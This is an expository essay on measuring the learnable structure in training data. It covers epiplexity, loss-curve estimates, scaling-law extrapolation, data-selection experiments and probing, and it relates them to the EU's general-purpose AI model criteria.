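Output type is a less reliable guide when a model produces language for a narrow purpose. Systems that sing lyrics supplied by the user or read text aloud pass the rough test, so the Commission has to exclude them by looking at what they can do. A household robot that produces only movements fails the test, even if it can carry out almost any spoken request. Under the guidelines, a model that fails still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to have significant generality. The decision in difficult cases therefore depends on the finished model's abilities.

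Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose measuring those abilities directly in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, evaluators would use a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels to test models in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combine the results into a single measure of generality. This would probably classify singing programs and household robots better than output type does, but a company could apply it only after training the model.

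## Can the demand be measured from the data or from small trial runs?

Judging a task from its written description relies heavily on opinion. A number calculated from the training data would be more objective. It should be high when a model must learn a lot to predict the data, and low when the data are trivial or impossible to predict.

### Why entropy and program length fail

Neither of the standard measures of information behaves this way. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome, E[log₂ 1/P(x)], where P(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin has one bit of entropy per toss, more than any biased coin, so a million tosses have a million bits. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A one-line program can print "01" half a million times, but almost every record of a million coin tosses needs a program about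 as long as the record itself. Fewer than one such record in a thousand can be shortened by even ten bits. Noise therefore scores highest on both measures, although studying past tosses doesn't help predict the next one.

Kolmogorov complexity can also be low for data that teach a learner a great deal. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, so a short program can produce everything AlphaZero learned, yet its network has tens of millions of parameters. A blog post, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, gives a similar example from mathematics, a short program that could eventually print every formal proof by going through every possible string of symbols and keeping the ones that a proof checker accepts. In both examples,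 the short description is useful only to someone with an enormous amount of computing power.

### Charging for the program and limiting its time

Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure called epiplexity, in the same paper as their hidden-input experiments. It is the size of the program that best compresses the data within a limit on computation. Let X be the data and T the limit. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

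|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The length of P* is the epiplexity. The second term for P* is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that much computing power.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 bits and there are only four candidate programs:

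| What the program does | Length | Bits to record the data | Total | Within the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 | Yes |
| Uses the common patterns | 800 | 6,000 | 6,800 | Yes |
| Uses common and rare patterns | 3,000 | 5,500 | 8,500 | Yes |
| Runs the exact rule behind the data | 300 | 0 | 300 | No |

The second program has the lowest total of those that run in time, so the epiplexity is 800 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 6,000. If the data were coin tosses, the first program would have the lowest total and the epiplexity would be 50. The definition also rules out the giant lookup table that could score perfectly in Othello, because storing the table would make the program far too long.

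### Reading the number off a training run

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each one absorbs. Counting the bits in the network's parameters would give far too high a figure, because a large network may have learned very little. The simplest estimate is instead the area between the loss curve and its final level:

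Σ (loss on each batch when the network first meets it − loss of the finished network on that batch).

To see why, imagine sending someone the training data in compressed form, using the network's own predictions as it learns. The receiver starts with an identical network, decodes each batch and trains on it in the same way before decoding the next, and ends up with the same finished network. The total message length is the sum of the losses. The finished network could have compressed the same data into a shorter message, so the number of extra bits is roughly the amount of information needed to build the network.

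This table gives three made-up training runs, with the average loss in bits per token over each successive 1,000 tokens:

| Data | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Area above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 bits |
| Short repeating pattern | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 bits |
| Stories | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 7,500 bits |

For the stories, the calculation is (4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) × 1,000 = 7,500. The network ends with a much higher loss on the stories than on the repeating pattern, but it has learned much more from them. The final loss measures only what the network still can't predict.

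Slow learning can inflate this estimate. If a network guesses at a yes-or-no question for a million examples and then suddenly finds the rule, the area is about a million bits, even if the rule fits on one line. Finzi and colleagues call this method crude and also use a stricter one, which trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up how far apart their predictions are at each step. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods ranked the paper's datasets similarly, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

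### Three rules of equal length

The stricter method gave very different results for three cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. A network received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Each rule is a list of eight bits, one for each combination of values of a cell and its two neighbours, so the programs that produced the three datasets were almost the same length.

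Under Rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the original row shifted 48 places. Networks learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under Rule 30, the loss did not fall, so the data counted as almost pure noise. Under Rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. The loss fell slowly throughout training, and the networks learned a lot of structure.

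Transformers learned four steps of Rule 30 in the hidden-input experiments, so the rule is not noise in itself. The networks could not predict 48 steps at once. Finzi and colleagues also cite a 2024 result from Shiyang Zhang and colleagues, who found that training on rules of the same complex class as Rule 54 helped most with later tasks.

### Chess with the ending first

Finzi and colleagues then changed only the order of the data. They wrote out human chess games from Lichess in two ways, either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. In terms of entropy, the order makes no difference:

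H(moves) + H(board | moves) = H(board) + H(moves | board).

For a real learner, predicting the moves from the final board is harder than predicting the final board from the moves, because it requires working out how the pieces could have got there. Anyone who knows the rules can follow the moves to the final board.

With enough computation, networks that received the board first had both a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. With little computation there was no difference, probably because the networks had learned only surface patterns common to both formats. Finzi and colleagues then trained the networks further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The board-first network was clearly better at judging positions on a nine-category scale from lost to winning, but no better at solving hard chess puzzles.

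The board-first network may have learned more about chess positions, as Finzi and colleagues suggest, but the format of the tests could also explain the results. The judging task gave the board, a dividing mark and then the answer, which is almost the format the board-first network was trained on. The puzzles were given as lists of moves. A test that described positions in a format new to both networks would distinguish the two explanations.

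### Text, chess and pictures

The same method can compare different kinds of data. Finzi and colleagues used 5 billion tokens of each kind and networks with up to 160 million parameters. They found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small greyscale pictures. The pictures contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure was also a tiny fraction of the information in the text and chess data.

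Finzi and colleagues offer this as a reason why training on text has helped with so many other tasks, while training on images has not. The ranking fits that explanation for text. But chess also scored higher than pictures of everyday things, and nobody would expect training on chess to give a network more information about the world outside the board. A high score can therefore come from breadth or from a lot of detail about one narrow domain.

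How researchers encode the data also affects the result. The networks read each picture as a row of 1,024 separate pixels. Replacing small patches of an image with codes from a learned dictionary hides some of the random detail and considerably raises the estimated amount of structure.

### Extrapolating to runs that nobody has done

Measuring a large dataset directly would require the large training run that a forecast is supposed to precede. Scaling laws offer a cheaper route. Researchers train a series of small models and fit a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

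L = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and the small runs determine the constants. The formula then gives the whole loss curve of a larger run, and so the area above its final level. With unlimited computation and M tokens of data, the area is

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β).

For text, Finzi and colleagues use β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion. With a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, their constants give about 5 billion bits, and for images encoded as a 32 × 32 grid of patches, about 14 billion. Text gives the largest figure because its β is small, meaning that its loss keeps improving for longer as the data grow.

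These figures are predictions from scaling laws that other researchers had published, and Finzi and colleagues didn't check them against a trillion-token run. They also rely on the loss-curve estimate, which is less accurate than the strict one and usually too high. A smooth formula also can't predict a sudden improvement. If a model would discover a new method only after a certain amount of training, small runs that stop earlier won't show it.

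### Does more structure mean better transfer?

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested whether epiplexity tracks what a model can do after training. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens of each of five kinds of text: web pages, Wikipedia, medical papers, scientific preprints and computer code. They then tested each model on seven tests of reasoning and general knowledge, without further training. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy was 0.88 (p = 0.05). Web pages had the highest epiplexity and accuracy, while preprints and code had the lowest. The overall magnitude of the models' parameters, which might also reflect how much they had learned, had no correlation with accuracy (0.01).

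Su and colleagues rightly call this "suggestive rather than conclusive". With only five data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99. The tests also mostly covered everyday language and situations, so they resembled web pages more than preprints or code, and that resemblance could explain much of the ranking. Su and colleagues calculated epiplexity from the full training runs, so the result doesn't show that a small trial would have predicted the ranking.

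Their second experiment did involve forecasting. During training on a mixture of 30 sources, they repeatedly fitted scaling laws to the losses so far and chose more data from the sources that they expected to add the most structure. The fitted losses were typically within about 2% of the observed ones, although this was within the same run. Average accuracy on ten tests was:

| Way of choosing data | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
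|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each source's size | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO, an earlier selection method | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| Highest expected gain in epiplexity | 39.5% | 43.3% |

The gains are small but in the expected direction. The fitted laws also estimate how much training on one source lowers the loss on another. Most sources had little effect on one another, so a model that learns a lot of structure from one kind of text may improve little on other kinds.

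Su and colleagues also trained a model to write text that would raise another model's epiplexity. When they rewarded it for text that was easy to predict, it repeated itself constantly. When they rewarded it only for how much the other model learned from the latest batch, its text drifted towards noise. Rewarding progress on all the text so far avoided both problems. Training on the resulting text raised the other model's average score on a set of language tests from 73.9 to 76.7, but training on text from an unmodified model raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain did not come from maximising epiplexity.

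### The same data, a different learner

Epiplexity depends on both the dataset and the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why language models that set themselves problems often stop improving. The problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model, and the right level changes as the model improves. A large model may learn a great deal from data that is only noise to a small one. A low epiplexity score in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that larger models would learn little from the task.

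The learner's design matters as well as its size. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compared image classifiers on artificial images for which the correct probabilities were known exactly. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, avoidable error fell by a factor of six for convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns all over an image, but by a factor of less than 1.2 for transformers. Someone who had tried only transformers could easily have concluded that the extra images contained little worth learning.

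### How much structure, but about what?

Epiplexity measures how much structure the data contains but not what that structure is about, so a developer cannot use it alone to determine whether a task demands a world model. Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) demonstrates the problem with two artificial datasets. Each sequence had a long background followed by two symbols and an answer. In some sequences, the answer followed a rule based on whether the two symbols belonged to the same group. Dataset A had a background full of nested, repeating patterns, but its answers followed the rule in only about 10% of sequences. Dataset B had a simpler background, and its answers followed the rule in about 95%. A scored higher on Li's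 measure of structure in all three runs, but in two of them, a probe for the answer did better on the network trained on B when the background changed.

This is weaker evidence against epiplexity than it seems, because Li scored each dataset by the lowest loss a network reached on it, and a network can reach a low loss on data with very little structure. The general point still holds for any measure that adds up everything a network has learned. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) proves a version of it for an approximation to epiplexity that is easier to calculate. The paper constructs two sets of internal representations with identical scores, where a simple classifier can do a task perfectly using one set but can only guess using the other.

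More accurate knowledge can even lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the result of 64 steps of Rule 54, either directly or by first writing out the row after every fourth step. With limited computation, direct prediction worked better. As computation increased, the networks predicting directly seemed to learn more about the travelling patterns and their collisions, and epiplexity rose. Past a certain amount of computation, writing out the intermediate rows suddenly became the better method, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The networks using that method had probably learned to apply the rule itself, which takes far less space to describe than its effects.

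For natural data such as text, Finzi and colleagues don't expect this to happen, because simulating the physics behind the data would take an impossible amount of computation. The possibility matters more for games and programs, where the exact rules are short. A network that flipped discs with one general procedure, instead of Othello-GPT's many separate rules, would have a better model of the game but could have a lower epiplexity. A low value can therefore mean that the data are noise, that they are trivial, or that the network has modelled them completely. The final loss identifies noise, but telling the other two cases apart requires looking at the task.

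### Predicting test scores

Developers more often use small runs to predict a larger model's loss or its scores on particular tests. Loss is easier to predict. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

Test scores are harder to predict because they can hide gradual progress. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 10% to 24%, but still gives a wrong answer 30%. It gets no credit until the right answer becomes the most probable, and then it gets full marks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues therefore predicted scores in two stages. They first predicted the loss on the correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy. Using small models trained with 1%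 of the compute used for the large ones, they predicted the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to within 2 percentage points on four tests. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined published results and found that accuracy followed a simple, predictable trend on only 39% of the tasks. Apparently minor choices, such as which dataset was used to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

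Choosing between datasets needs less precision, since a developer only has to know which is better. For *DataDecide*, Ian Magnusson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text datasets. When they compared two datasets, the one that scored better with 150-million-parameter models was also better with billion-parameter models about 80% of the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. This method has been tested more thoroughly than epiplexity so far, but it can only reveal knowledge that the developer thought to test for in advance.

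### Probing small models

Probes come closest to answering the original question. A developer could train small networks on a new task, probe them for the underlying state, and measure what fraction of the possible improvement over simple summaries of the input the probes achieve. For ordinary text, this would cover only a sample of facts, since nobody can write down the whole state.

There is little direct evidence on how well probes of small networks predict what large ones will represent. In Walker and Lyons's chess experiments, small transformers did much worse than small recurrent networks, so a developer who had tried only small transformers might have blamed the task when the difficulty came largely from the type of network. Training networks of several sizes would show whether the probes' accuracy is still rising with size, which is more informative than a single score.
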